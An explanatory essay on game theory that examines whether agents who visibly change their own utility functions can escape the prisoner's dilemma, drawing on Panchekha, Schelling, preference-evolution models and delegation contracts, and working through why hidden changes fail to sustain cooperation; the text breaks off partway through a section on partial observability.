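# Credible signals and the choice of one's own utility function in social dilemmas

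## How choosing a different utility function can make cooperation rational

In a social dilemma, such as overfishing or an arms race, each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Most remedies change the agents' circumstances, for example by having a court punish defectors or by having the agents meet often enough to retaliate. A less familiar remedy is to change what the agents want. If an agent came to want something slightly different, cooperating might become the best way to get what it wants, even without a court to enforce cooperation. The change helps only if it also changes what the other agents do, and they can respond only to what they can detect. The two main questions are therefore when an agent has reason to change what it wants and what could serve as a credible signal of the change, meaning an observable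 sign that agents who have changed give and that other agents cannot give or would not find worth giving.

### The dilemma in numbers

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other.

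A gentler story with the same structure comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 5. If both hand over, each ends up with 5. If both keep, each has 1. If Bill keeps while Rose hands over, Bill has two caps, worth 6, and Rose has nothing. Handing over is cooperating and keeping is defecting, which gives this table (the first number in each cell belongs to the agent choosing the row):

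| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses to maximise that number. The function reflects everything the agent cares about, including other people. If Bill felt bad about taking both caps, the table would already show less than 6 for that outcome.

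If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for him in both cases, which means that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 6 instead of 5 by defecting. It still pays more than taking turns betraying each other, which would give each agent an average of 3.

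Game theorists normally also assume common knowledge, meaning that every agent is rational and knows the payoffs, every agent knows this about the others, every agent knows that they all know it, and so on without end. The dilemma itself requires very little of this. Because defection dominates, each player need only know its own payoffs for the dilemma to arise, according to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bill is right to keep his cap even if he knows nothing about what Rose wants. Cooperation through changed wants requires more knowledge, because Bill's best action then depends on what Rose wants.

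### Choosing what to want, then playing

The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha sets out the idea in a short essay, *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma*. An agent tired of always ending at 1, 1 comes to see its own readiness to betray as the cause. It acquires a distaste for defecting against a partner who cooperates, which lowers the value of that outcome from 6 to 4 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Panchekha mentions conscience and shame as possible names for the new feeling, but his argument doesn't depend on either.

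Panchekha models this as a game by adding a stage before the dilemma, in which both agents simultaneously choose either the original utility function, with its 6, or the changed one, with its 4. Each agent makes this choice according to its original utility function, then plays the dilemma according to the one it has chosen. This division is needed because an agent that judged the change by its new function could approve of almost anything. Panchekha also assumes, provisionally, that each agent sees the other's choice before play begins and that their rationality is common knowledge. The game can then be solved by backward induction, working out how play would go for each pair of utility functions and then which function an agent would choose if it foresaw this.

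If neither agent changes, they are in the ordinary dilemma and get 1 each.

If only Bill changes his utility function, defection still dominates for Rose, and Bill can see this. He would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he defects too, and each gets 1 again. Bill's new distaste for betraying a cooperator has no effect because Rose defects.

If both change, the table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
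|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection no longer dominates. If the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 4. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Each agent now does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability one half. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 5q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. These are equal when q = 1/2, so neither agent can gain by changing strategy.

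Panchekha values this mixed equilibrium at 2.5 for each agent, which is correct under the changed utility function. But each agent uses its original utility function to decide whether to change, and by that function a successful betrayal is still worth 6. Each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, so the equilibrium is worth (5 + 0 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 3. The argument still holds with this correction, because 3 and 2.5 both lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

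If the partner keeps its original utility function in the first stage, an agent gets 1 whether or not it changes its own. If the partner changes, the agent gets 1 by not changing and 5, 3 or 1 by changing, depending on which equilibrium follows. A visible change therefore never lowers the agent's payoff and may raise it. Both agents changing and then cooperating is an equilibrium of the two-stage game, and Panchekha concludes that two rational agents can escape the dilemma by choosing to change their values. A follow-up essay, *Moral Prisoners*, explains that the change is safe because an agent with the new distaste can still punish a partner who defects, and mutual cooperation has become stable.

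Mutual cooperation can be stable without being inevitable. Two agents who both keep their original utility are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. Two agents who have both changed, and can see that they have, may still defect because each expects the other to. The philosopher Duncan Macintosh (1991) raises this second problem in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, for agents who most prefer mutual cooperation. He argues that if they act in secret from each other, knowing that they share this preference is not enough to give either a reason to cooperate.

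The problem is less serious the more the agent dislikes betraying a cooperator. If x is the changed value of betraying a cooperator, cooperating is the better choice whenever the partner's probability of cooperating exceeds 1 / (6 − x). With x at 4, the agent has to think its partner more likely than not to cooperate. With x at 4.9, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the agent has to be about 91 per cent sure of its partner. With x at 0, about 17 per cent is enough. An agent that wants to benefit from the change would therefore do well to lower x further than equilibrium requires. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the value of x, though, because being the only cooperator is worth 0 and defecting alongside a defector is worth 1.

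### Why the taste has to be conditional

This visible change doesn't leave Bill worse off, because it makes him cooperate with cooperators and leaves him as ready as before to defect against everyone else. A taste for cooperating with everybody would leave him worse off if Rose didn't change too. Suppose Bill subtracts 2 from his utility for every outcome in which he defects, so that 6 becomes 4 and 1 becomes −1. Cooperation now dominates for him, since 5 is more than 4 and 0 is more than −1. An unchanged Rose defects and gets 6, while Bill gets 0 by his original utility function instead of the 1 he would have got without changing.

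The damage goes further than Bill's own loss. The next table gives the row agent's payoff, by its original utility, for each pair of tastes, on the hopeful assumption that two conditional cooperators do manage to cooperate:

| Own taste | Partner: original | Partner: conditional | Partner: unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional** | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Unconditional** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

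If Bill becomes an unconditional cooperator, Rose does best by keeping her original utility function and taking the payoff of 6. But if she does that, Bill would have done better with either of the other two utility functions. So no equilibrium in pure strategies includes an unconditional cooperator.

Macintosh reached the same conclusion using the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1974 described two ways a moral person's preferences might differ from a prisoner's. An agent with what Sen called Assurance preferences ranks mutual cooperation first, betraying a cooperator second, mutual defection third and being betrayed last, which is the order of Panchekha's 5, 4, 1 and 0. An agent with Sen's other-regarding preferences would rather cooperate whatever its partner does. Macintosh argues that nobody in a prisoner's dilemma could rationally adopt other-regarding preferences. If the partner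 doesn't adopt them too, it exploits the agent, and if the partner does, the agent would have done better to keep its original preferences and exploit the partner.

He also finds Assurance preferences unsatisfactory, because an agent who has them cooperates with unconditional cooperators and so gets 5 instead of 6. He proposes a more elaborate ordering, whose holder defects against known defectors and unconditional cooperators but cooperates with partners who share the ordering. He adds a direct preference for cooperating with such partners, so that two of them don't each wait for the other to cooperate first. This deals with the selection problem, which Panchekha's lowering of a single number does not. But partners must now recognise much more, namely a whole set of attitudes to different kinds of agent. The extra gain from defecting against unconditional cooperators is also doubtful where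 everyone chooses preferences rationally, because unconditional cooperators would then be scarce.

*Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, by Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, gives the general theory, in which agents may adopt any utility function. A pair of actions is a "mental equilibrium" if it is a Nash equilibrium under some pair of adopted utility functions that neither agent has reason to change. An agent has reason to change its function if a different one would lead, in some equilibrium of the resulting game, to an outcome that the agent prefers by its original payoffs.

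For two-agent games, the test reduces to whether each agent gets at least the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In the running example that payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass. One-sided betrayal fails because the victim gets 0.

Their more useful result is that, leaving ties aside, mutual cooperation survives in a prisoner's dilemma only if each agent has come to prefer it to betraying a cooperator and still prefers mutual defection to being betrayed. Panchekha's utilities meet both conditions, with mutual cooperation worth 5 against 4 for betraying a cooperator, and mutual defection worth 1 against 0 for being betrayed. If the first preference is missing, the agents betray each other, and if the second is missing, one exploits the other.

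Ordinary altruism cannot meet both requirements in the running example. If Bill hands over his cap, he loses 1 and Rose gains 5, whether or not she hands over hers. If he cares about Rose's payoff more than one fifth as much as his own, he hands over his cap whatever she does. If he cares less than that, he keeps it in both cases. So no degree of altruism makes him hand over his cap only when Rose hands over hers. Winter and colleagues make this argument for a dilemma with slightly different payoffs.

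A dislike of inequality does better here. If each unit by which Bill is ahead of Rose lowers his utility by more than a sixth of a unit, his utility from betraying her falls from 6 to below the 5 he gets from mutual cooperation, and he becomes a conditional cooperator. But this depends on the symmetry of the example. Winter and colleagues construct an asymmetric dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the agents 40 and 60, and a betrayal by the poorer one gives both 45. Betrayal then gives the poorer agent 5 more and also removes the inequality it dislikes.

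In the mental equilibrium model, as in Panchekha's, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a mental equilibrium. Cooperation is the only equilibrium in a stricter version, where the agents can coordinate changes to their preferences as a group. Cooperation therefore seems to require some joint choice as well as the right preferences.

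Macintosh himself wonders whether people have direct rational control over what they want. Winter and colleagues think that some feelings come close to being under such control. They imagine a passenger whose flight has been cancelled and who learns that an acquaintance got a seat on another plane by being forceful with the airline staff. The passenger soon becomes genuinely angry because anger would be useful. Winter and colleagues also cite an experiment of Winter's in which people's emotional reactions to how another player had divided a sum of money depended strongly on whether reacting could benefit them. Alternatively, natural selection may have given people moral feelings because such feelings commit them, in which case nobody has to choose. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* traces this suggestion to the economist Robert Frank. Anger at airline staff is still quite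 different from a lasting change to one entry in a utility function, so the model is best read as an idealisation when applied to people.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The idea that an agent can gain by making some of its own options worse is older than any of these models. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that it came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it in practice. He published the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

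Schelling's main example is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but announcing a refusal to go higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows that the buyer would give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer would therefore refuse to pay it, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling warns that the bet sacrifices flexibility for nothing unless the seller can see and understand it, and that the seller may pay the third party to call it off.

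Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes making a commitment, a promise or a threat as selectively, visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. Lowering a 6 to a 4 in one cell of the table is an example. Schelling also worked out that the reduction must exceed what the agent would gain by going back on the commitment, and that a smaller reduction is just a loss. In the running example, the agent gains 1 by betraying, so any reduction greater than 1 is enough.

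Schelling's buyer, however, keeps the same tastes and faces a penalty from outside. If Bill were fined 2 for betraying Rose, that outcome would be worth 4 to him by any measure, including his original utility. If he instead came to dislike betraying her, it would still be worth 6 by his original utility, and only what he does would change. This is why the mixed equilibrium is worth 2.5 to agents who have arranged to be fined and 3 to agents who have changed their tastes.

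Schelling's house buyer also profits at the seller's expense. Panchekha suspects that changing one's values can never help by hurting somebody else. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where any player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, but it seems false in general. A buyer who truly came to hate paying more than $16,000, and whose hatred the seller could see, would gain as much at the seller's expense as Schelling's buyer does by making the bet.

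One commitment is enough in the house sale, while a single changed agent achieved nothing in the dilemma, because the order of play is different. Schelling observes that in a game of the prisoner's-dilemma type, both agents must be able to bind themselves if they move together. If they move one after the other, only one must be able to, and the other can go first. Suppose an unchanged Rose moves first, and a changed Bill sees what she does before he moves. He will answer cooperation with cooperation (5 over 4) and defection with defection (1 over 0). Rose is therefore choosing between 5 and 1, so she cooperates. Bill's visible change is enough by itself, and it also rules out mutual defection, because Rose no longer has to guess what he will do. Having to choose at the same time is why both agents must change, and why two well-disposed agents may still defect.

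Promising to cooperate, or adopting a disposition to cooperate, is not the same as changing one's utility function. A promise leaves Bill's wants as they were. He would still get 6 by breaking it, so promising does not by itself make it rational to keep the promise. Macintosh makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that rational agents would dispose themselves to cooperate with anyone similarly disposed. Macintosh replies that once the partner has acted, an agent does better by dropping the disposition. A changed utility function avoids this problem. If Bill considered returning to his old utility function just before playing against a cooperative Rose, he would judge the choice by his new one. It assigns 4 to the betrayal that would follow and 5 to staying as he is, so he would not switch back.

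A contract penalizes defection from outside, as does a bond that the defector forfeits. A contract therefore depends on an authority that can punish a breach and on someone being able to tell that a breach has occurred, the two conditions Schelling lists for enforcing any agreement. Reputation deters betrayal by harming the betrayer's later dealings, so it gives no protection in a single meeting that nobody else will hear about. A changed utility function would be most valuable in that kind of meeting.

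Choosing one's own utility function is probably most similar to delegation, in which an agent hands the decision to somebody whose incentives already differ from its own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for machines that can cooperate with people and each other, lists delegation as one way to make commitments, along with reputation, contracts and hardware.

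The argument so far relies on Panchekha's provisional assumption that each agent can see the other's new utility function. He was unsure how much of this assumption he needed. The open questions at the end of *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* include how credible the change must be and whether it must be credible at all. Perhaps two prisoners could each change their values in private, then compare notes and find that both somehow feel like cooperating. *Moral Prisoners*, which goes on to imagine "moral" agents who are known to always choose their utility functions in this way, also asks whether each prisoner must do something to prove the new utility function or whether a simple change of heart is enough.

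## Why a change nobody can see does not sustain cooperation

In *Moral Prisoners*, Panchekha argues that a change to one's utility function has to be credible, because common knowledge of rationality leads agents to an equilibrium only if what each of them wants is also common knowledge. If Bill and Rose each change in private, each may still believe that the other has not, and then both defect, which Panchekha describes as an equilibrium, but a dumb one.

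Two agents who had both changed their utility functions might get past this misunderstanding with some luck or trust. A harder problem is that if nobody can see which utility function an agent has chosen, the agent has no reason in the first place to adopt one that would make it cooperate.

### What a hidden choice is worth

Suppose the two-stage game is as before, except that neither Bill nor Rose sees which utility function the other has chosen. Rose's action then cannot depend on whether Bill has changed his utility function.

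Let q be the probability that Rose cooperates. If Bill changes his utility function and then cooperates, he gets 5 if Rose cooperates and 0 if she defects, so his expected payoff is 5q. If he keeps his original utility function and defects, he gets 6 if Rose cooperates and 1 if she defects, so his expected payoff is 6q + (1 − q), or 5q + 1. Bill therefore does better by 1 if he keeps his original utility function and defects, whatever q is.

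Things were different when Rose could see. The next table gives Bill's payoff, by his original utility, when Rose has changed and will cooperate with anyone she believes to be a cooperator:

| Bill's plan | Rose sees his choice | Rose cannot see it and trusts him |
|---|---|---|
| **Change and cooperate** | 5 | 5 |
| **Keep the original and defect** | 1 | 6 |

If Rose could see Bill's choice, he would lose 4 by keeping his original utility function, because she would defect in response. If she can't see it, he gains 1 by keeping it and defecting, whatever she does. Keeping and defecting therefore strictly dominates changing and cooperating, just as defection dominated cooperation in the original dilemma. So no equilibrium has an agent secretly change and then cooperate, even with a small probability.

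The argument does not rule out secret changes that make no difference. If Bill acquires the distaste for betrayal and then defects anyway, he gets what he would have got without it. Some equilibria therefore contain agents who have changed, but everyone in them defects and gets 1.

Cooperation also fails when Rose moves first, although in that order of play a visible change by Bill alone was enough to sustain it. Suppose she thinks he has changed with probability p. Her expected payoff is 5p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if p is above one fifth. But if there is any chance that she will cooperate, Bill does better by staying as he is and defecting for a payoff of 6. Rose can work this out, so she has no reason to trust him, and she defects.

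If two prisoners who reason alike are bound to choose alike, Bill can cooperate without first changing what he wants. A defender of private changes might use that assumption to argue that Bill's real options are 5, if both change and cooperate, and 1, if neither does. Panchekha also writes that both prisoners do the same. This argument denies that Rose's action is independent of Bill's choice. If it were sound, it would apply equally to the original dilemma, because Bill would also be choosing between 5 and 1 there.

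It is also not enough for Rose to know how Bill chooses his utility function. Panchekha defines a moral agent as one known to act on whichever utility function best serves its original one. If Rose knows only that Bill chooses this way but cannot see the result, she should infer that he has kept his original function, because it serves him best when the choice is hidden. Panchekha's definition avoids this problem only by requiring that others also know which function the agent ends up with. He leaves open what could stop such an agent from falsely claiming to have changed.

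### Agents who really have changed

People may come to dislike betrayal for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as their upbringing. Suppose this has happened to Bill. Cooperating is then worth 5q to him and defecting is worth 3q + 1, as in the mixed equilibrium, so he cooperates only if q is at least one half.

Since an unchanged Rose always defects, q cannot exceed the probability that she has changed. If Bill puts that probability at 40 per cent, and is sure that a changed Rose would cooperate, cooperating is worth 2 to him and defecting is worth 2.2, so he defects. Rose may also have changed and be making the same calculation about him. If so, they both defect and get 1 each, although both would have liked to cooperate. Even if Bill is certain that Rose has changed, he will defect if he thinks she doubts him enough to defect.

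If most people have changed and everyone knows it, strangers can cooperate without seeing each other's utility functions, but unchanged agents still earn more. Suppose 80 per cent have changed and cooperate, and agents are paired at random. Measured by original utility, a changed agent earns 5 × 0.8 = 4 on average, and an unchanged agent earns 6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 5. The unchanged agent is again ahead by 1, as it would be at any other percentage.

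Whether this lead destroys cooperation depends on how utility functions spread. The changed agents do not want to go back, because by their own function staying as they are is worth 4, while going back and betraying people would be worth 4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4. But if newcomers choose by the original utility function, or copy whoever earns most, the share of changed agents will shrink. Once it drops below half, the remaining changed agents stop cooperating and everybody gets 1. From then on the distaste for betrayal no longer lowers its holders' payoffs, so it may survive without affecting what anybody does.

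A stronger distaste for betraying a cooperator would keep cooperation going for longer, since an agent that values such betrayal at 0 needs only about a 17 per cent chance that its partner will cooperate. But unchanged agents still earn 1 more than this agent, and its distaste can leave it worse off than if everybody defected. This happens when 18 per cent of partners cooperate, because the agent still cooperates and earns only 0.9 by its original utility. Lowering the value of betrayal further than equilibrium requires is therefore risky when others cannot see the change, though it is a sensible precaution when they can.

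### Preference evolution with hidden preferences

Economists have studied hidden preferences mostly in models of preference evolution. Agents in these models act on their preferences, and their material payoffs determine which preferences spread through reproduction or imitation. The agents do not have to choose a utility function. Material payoff corresponds to original utility in Panchekha's model, because it is the standard by which a preference succeeds or fails.

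*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) uses a fishing example to show how much depends on what agents can see. Two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort reduces the other's return. A fisher who puts in effort x while the other puts in y gets a material payoff of (10 − y/2)x − x². Two ordinary fishers, who care only about their own payoffs, each put in 4 and get 16. A few spiteful fishers then join the population, and they subtract half of the other person's payoff from their own when choosing their effort. If an ordinary fisher can see that the other is spiteful, the spiteful one puts in about 4.52 and the ordinary one cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher gets about 16.02, slightly more than the 16 an ordinary fisher gets when paired with another, so spite spreads.

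If the spite is hidden, the same payoffs give the opposite result, because the spiteful fisher's whole advantage came from making the other person fish less. Ordinary fishers still put in 4, since nearly everyone they meet is ordinary. The spiteful fisher's best response is then 4.5, which brings in 15.75.

In *Choosing one's preferences*, Lecouteux finds something similar for players who deliberately choose their preferences before a game. They commit themselves whenever the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding, so these are games in which a player can gain by moving first.

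Two papers published in 2001 give general results for hidden preferences. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya consider a population whose members meet at random to play a game. The game's payoffs measure fitness, and the players' preferences may differ greatly from those payoffs. Ely and Yilankaya show that when evolution selects individuals by the fitness of the actions they choose, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the fitness payoffs. The running example has only one such equilibrium, in which everybody defects. The theorem restricts only behaviour, so the population can include agents who dislike betrayal as long as they defect too.

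Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, compare visible and hidden preferences. When people can see each other's preferences and interact in subgroups of the population, other preferences can invade a population of people who care only about their own material payoff. When people cannot see each other's preferences, purely self-interested ones are globally stable in a large set of environments, which means roughly that the population moves towards them from any starting mixture. In the hidden case, players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as levels of effort, so the model fits the fishers more closely than it fits Bill and Rose.

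*On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) explains why self-interest does so well when preferences are hidden. A selfish agent that correctly anticipates how others will act always gets the highest material payoff available to it, which agents with other preferences can equal but not exceed. This reasoning fails when preferences are visible, because others then act differently towards a selfish agent.

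In his introduction to the 2001 journal symposium on the evolution of preferences, the economist Larry Samuelson wrote that the results posed a challenge to the whole approach, which it could meet only if observability were itself "endogenously determined within the model", as Gamba quotes him. A model that simply assumes visible preferences assumes what makes cooperation possible. It leaves unexplained why cooperative agents are recognisable and why selfish agents do not come to look like them. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this dependence on observability in a more general model. In 2011, Robson and Samuelson proposed that economists should model how signals of preferences evolve together with people's reactions to them. The challenge applies equally to Panchekha's model, which assumes that the prisoners can see each other's choice.

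### Secret contracts

Economists who study delegation face the same problem. A company's owner can gain by hiring a manager whose pay rewards aggressive competition, because rivals who know about the contract will give way. But rivals usually cannot read the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether it can still work as a commitment in that case. According to Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, he showed that in the basic case a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with unobservable delegation as without it. Unobservable delegation therefore does not change the equilibrium outcome of a game with only one Nash equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

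The same reasoning applies to delegation as to a hidden change of utility. Suppose Bill pays a delegate to cooperate on his behalf. If Rose cannot read the contract, Bill gains 1 by secretly paying the delegate to defect instead.

Katz's negative answer holds when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and manager, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. An owner may then need certain terms to motivate the manager or share risk, and those terms may also commit the manager in dealings with rivals. Rivals can expect such terms without reading them, because the owner has reason to include them anyway. Similarly, if Bill had some other good reason to acquire a distaste for betrayal, and Rose knew that reason, she might reasonably expect him to have the distaste without seeing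 it. The argument against hidden changes assumes that Bill chooses his utility function with only this game in mind.

Other exceptions depend on the structure of the game. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which secret delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives an incentive scheme or direct instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely outsiders are to see the arrangement.

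Koçkesen and Ok work through a bargaining game in which the proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate but can't see the terms of the contract. The proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder can instead hire a delegate for less than $4 in total. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either.

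The high offer gives the proposer $1 for certain, and the low offer gives $5 if the contract is weak. The proposer therefore makes the high offer if the tough contract seems at least 80 per cent likely. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should believe the contract is tough, because the visible decision to hire a delegate is evidence about the hidden terms. Hiring costs money, and a responder who expected a low offer would be wasting that money on a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok also describe equilibria in which the proposer believes the contract is weak and the responder therefore hires nobody, but they regard that belief as unreasonable.

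Secrecy does less damage here than in the prisoner's dilemma because the delegate never has to carry out the threat in the tough contract. A weak delegate would accept the proposer's high offer just as a tough one would, so the responder gains nothing by secretly writing a weak contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bill's commitment is a promise he has to keep whenever Rose cooperates. Keeping it leaves him 1 worse off by his original utility function, and he can avoid that loss by secretly leaving the function unchanged.

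The general theorem of Koçkesen and Ok reflects this difference, because it requires the game without delegates to have a Nash equilibrium that gives the delegating side more than it would otherwise expect. The prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium, whether the players move together or in turn. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, a later article in *Economic Theory*, covers sequential games in which both sides can sign secret contracts. In these games, the contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and so can make both better off. In the running example, the only Nash equilibrium outcome gives each player 1, which each can already guarantee, so secret contracts cannot produce cooperation even when both sides sign them.

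Experimental evidence also casts some doubt on Koçkesen and Ok's view that people would infer from a hidden contract that the delegate is tough. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play an ultimatum game, the same kind of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining. When a responder used a delegate under terms the proposer could not observe, the responder's share fell, and proposers thought the delegate more willing to accept a low offer.

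### When like meets like

The evolutionary results of 2001 assume that people meet at random. In reality, people deal disproportionately with relatives, neighbours and others who share their religion or schooling. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that such non-random matching can favour cooperative preferences even when people cannot see each other's preferences.

Their central figure, *homo moralis*, gives some weight to its own payoff and some to what would happen if its partner acted as it does. If x is its own strategy, y is its partner's and π is the material payoff, its utility function is

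u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

The degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0 to 1. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish. An agent with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did the same, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

In the running example, an agent with κ = 1/4 that faces a cooperator gets 5 from cooperating and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75 from defecting. If it faces a defector, it gets 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates in both cases. Any agent with κ above one fifth does the same, and any agent with κ below one fifth defects in both cases. So *homo moralis* does not have to guess what its partner will do in this game, unlike Panchekha's changed agent.

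Alger and Weibull use an index of assortativity, σ, to measure how strongly individuals tend to meet others of their own type. For a very rare type, σ is the probability that one of its members meets another member. Their main result is that evolution selects a degree of morality, κ, equal to σ. More exactly, *homo moralis* with κ = σ resists invasion by any rare type that would act differently, provided that this *homo moralis* always has a unique best response. If σ is 0, the stable preference is pure selfishness, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo.

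In the running example with σ equal to one quarter, cooperators earn more than defectors whether they are rare or common. A few cooperators in a population of defectors meet each other a quarter of the time and earn 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 on average, while the defectors earn 1. A few defectors in a population of cooperators also meet each other a quarter of the time and earn 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75, while the cooperators earn 5. *Homo moralis* uses these same numbers to decide what to do, because its utility function values each action at what a rare type taking it would earn.

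An index of one quarter is not especially high. Suppose each child takes its preferences from one of its two parents at random. If a child has a rare preference, almost certainly only one parent has it too, and a full sibling has an even chance of taking it from that parent. So σ between siblings is one half, well above the one fifth that cooperation requires.

Alger and Weibull's result removes the evolutionary argument's assumption that an agent's type carries no information about its partner's. It is less help to someone deciding whether to change in secret. If family or schooling determines whom Bill meets, he will meet the same people whether he changes or not. They will cooperate with the same probability q, and he will still get 1 more by keeping his original utility function and defecting. A secret change would bring him better partners only if people sorted themselves by their current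 utility functions, which they could do only if something revealed those functions.

### False beliefs that experience does not correct

Gamba questions a different assumption of the evolutionary results, that agents correctly anticipate how others will act, as they do in a Nash equilibrium. Gamba uses a weaker concept, self-confirming equilibrium, in which an agent's expectations only have to agree with what the agent observes. For example, a person who never trusts anybody may wrongly believe that nobody is trustworthy and never see anything to correct the mistake.

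Gamba's example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first passes and the second stops, the payoffs are 0 and 2. If both pass, the first player moves again and can stop, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or pass, for payoffs of 2 and 4. Altruists, who care about the sum of the two payoffs, always pass. Selfish players expect others to behave as they would, so they stop at the first opportunity.

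If q is the share of altruists in the population and each player is equally likely to have either role, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn q + 1/2. Once altruists make up more than a quarter of the population, they do better and eventually take over, even though nobody can see who is an altruist. The selfish players do worse because they stop too early to find out how often others would have passed.

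A similar mistake can protect changed agents in the running example if one player moves first. Let p be the share of agents who have changed, and let each agent be equally likely to move first or second. Suppose unchanged agents defect when they move first because they wrongly expect everybody to answer cooperation with defection, while changed agents are more hopeful and cooperate. Measured by the original utility function, changed agents then earn (9p + 1)/2 on average, and unchanged agents earn (5p + 2)/2. Changed agents earn more when p exceeds one quarter, the same threshold as in Gamba's example.

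This advantage disappears if the unchanged agents learn the truth. They would then cooperate when moving first, hoping to meet a changed agent, but still betray cooperators when moving second. Since every first mover would cooperate, unchanged agents would earn (5p + 6)/2 on average and changed agents only (5p + 5)/2. Gamba acknowledges the same weakness in the centipede game, where selfish players with more accurate beliefs do better than altruists and increase in number. Gamba argues that occasional experiments need not correct the false beliefs, since a selfish player who tries passing and sees the other player pass too may think the other player made a mistake. But if players learned each other's preferences after every game, selfish players could work out how altruists behave, and the equilibrium would no longer be consistent with everyone believing that the others are rational.

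Gamba's argument assumes that players remain ignorant, rather than that their expectations are correct. It works only where a player's best action depends on what that player expects. This is not the case when Bill and Rose move at the same time, because an agent that has not changed its utility function then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever it believes.

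## How reliably the change must be seen

Most real cases lie between a change that everybody can see and one that nobody can. Rose may know Bill slightly, or have watched him deal with other people, and so have some chance of telling what he wants. Suppose at first that she always recognises Bill as changed if he has changed his utility function, but if he has kept his original one, she recognises this with probability p and otherwise takes him for changed. Suppose also that Rose has changed, and cooperates unless she recognises her partner as unchanged.

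If Bill changes his utility function and cooperates, he gets 5. If he keeps his original one and defects, he gets 1 when Rose recognises that he hasn't changed, which happens with probability p, and 6 when she doesn't. His average payoff from not changing is therefore p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p. Changing is at least as good for him when 5 ≥ 6 − 5p, or p ≥ 1/5, so Rose needs to recognise only one in five unchanged agents.

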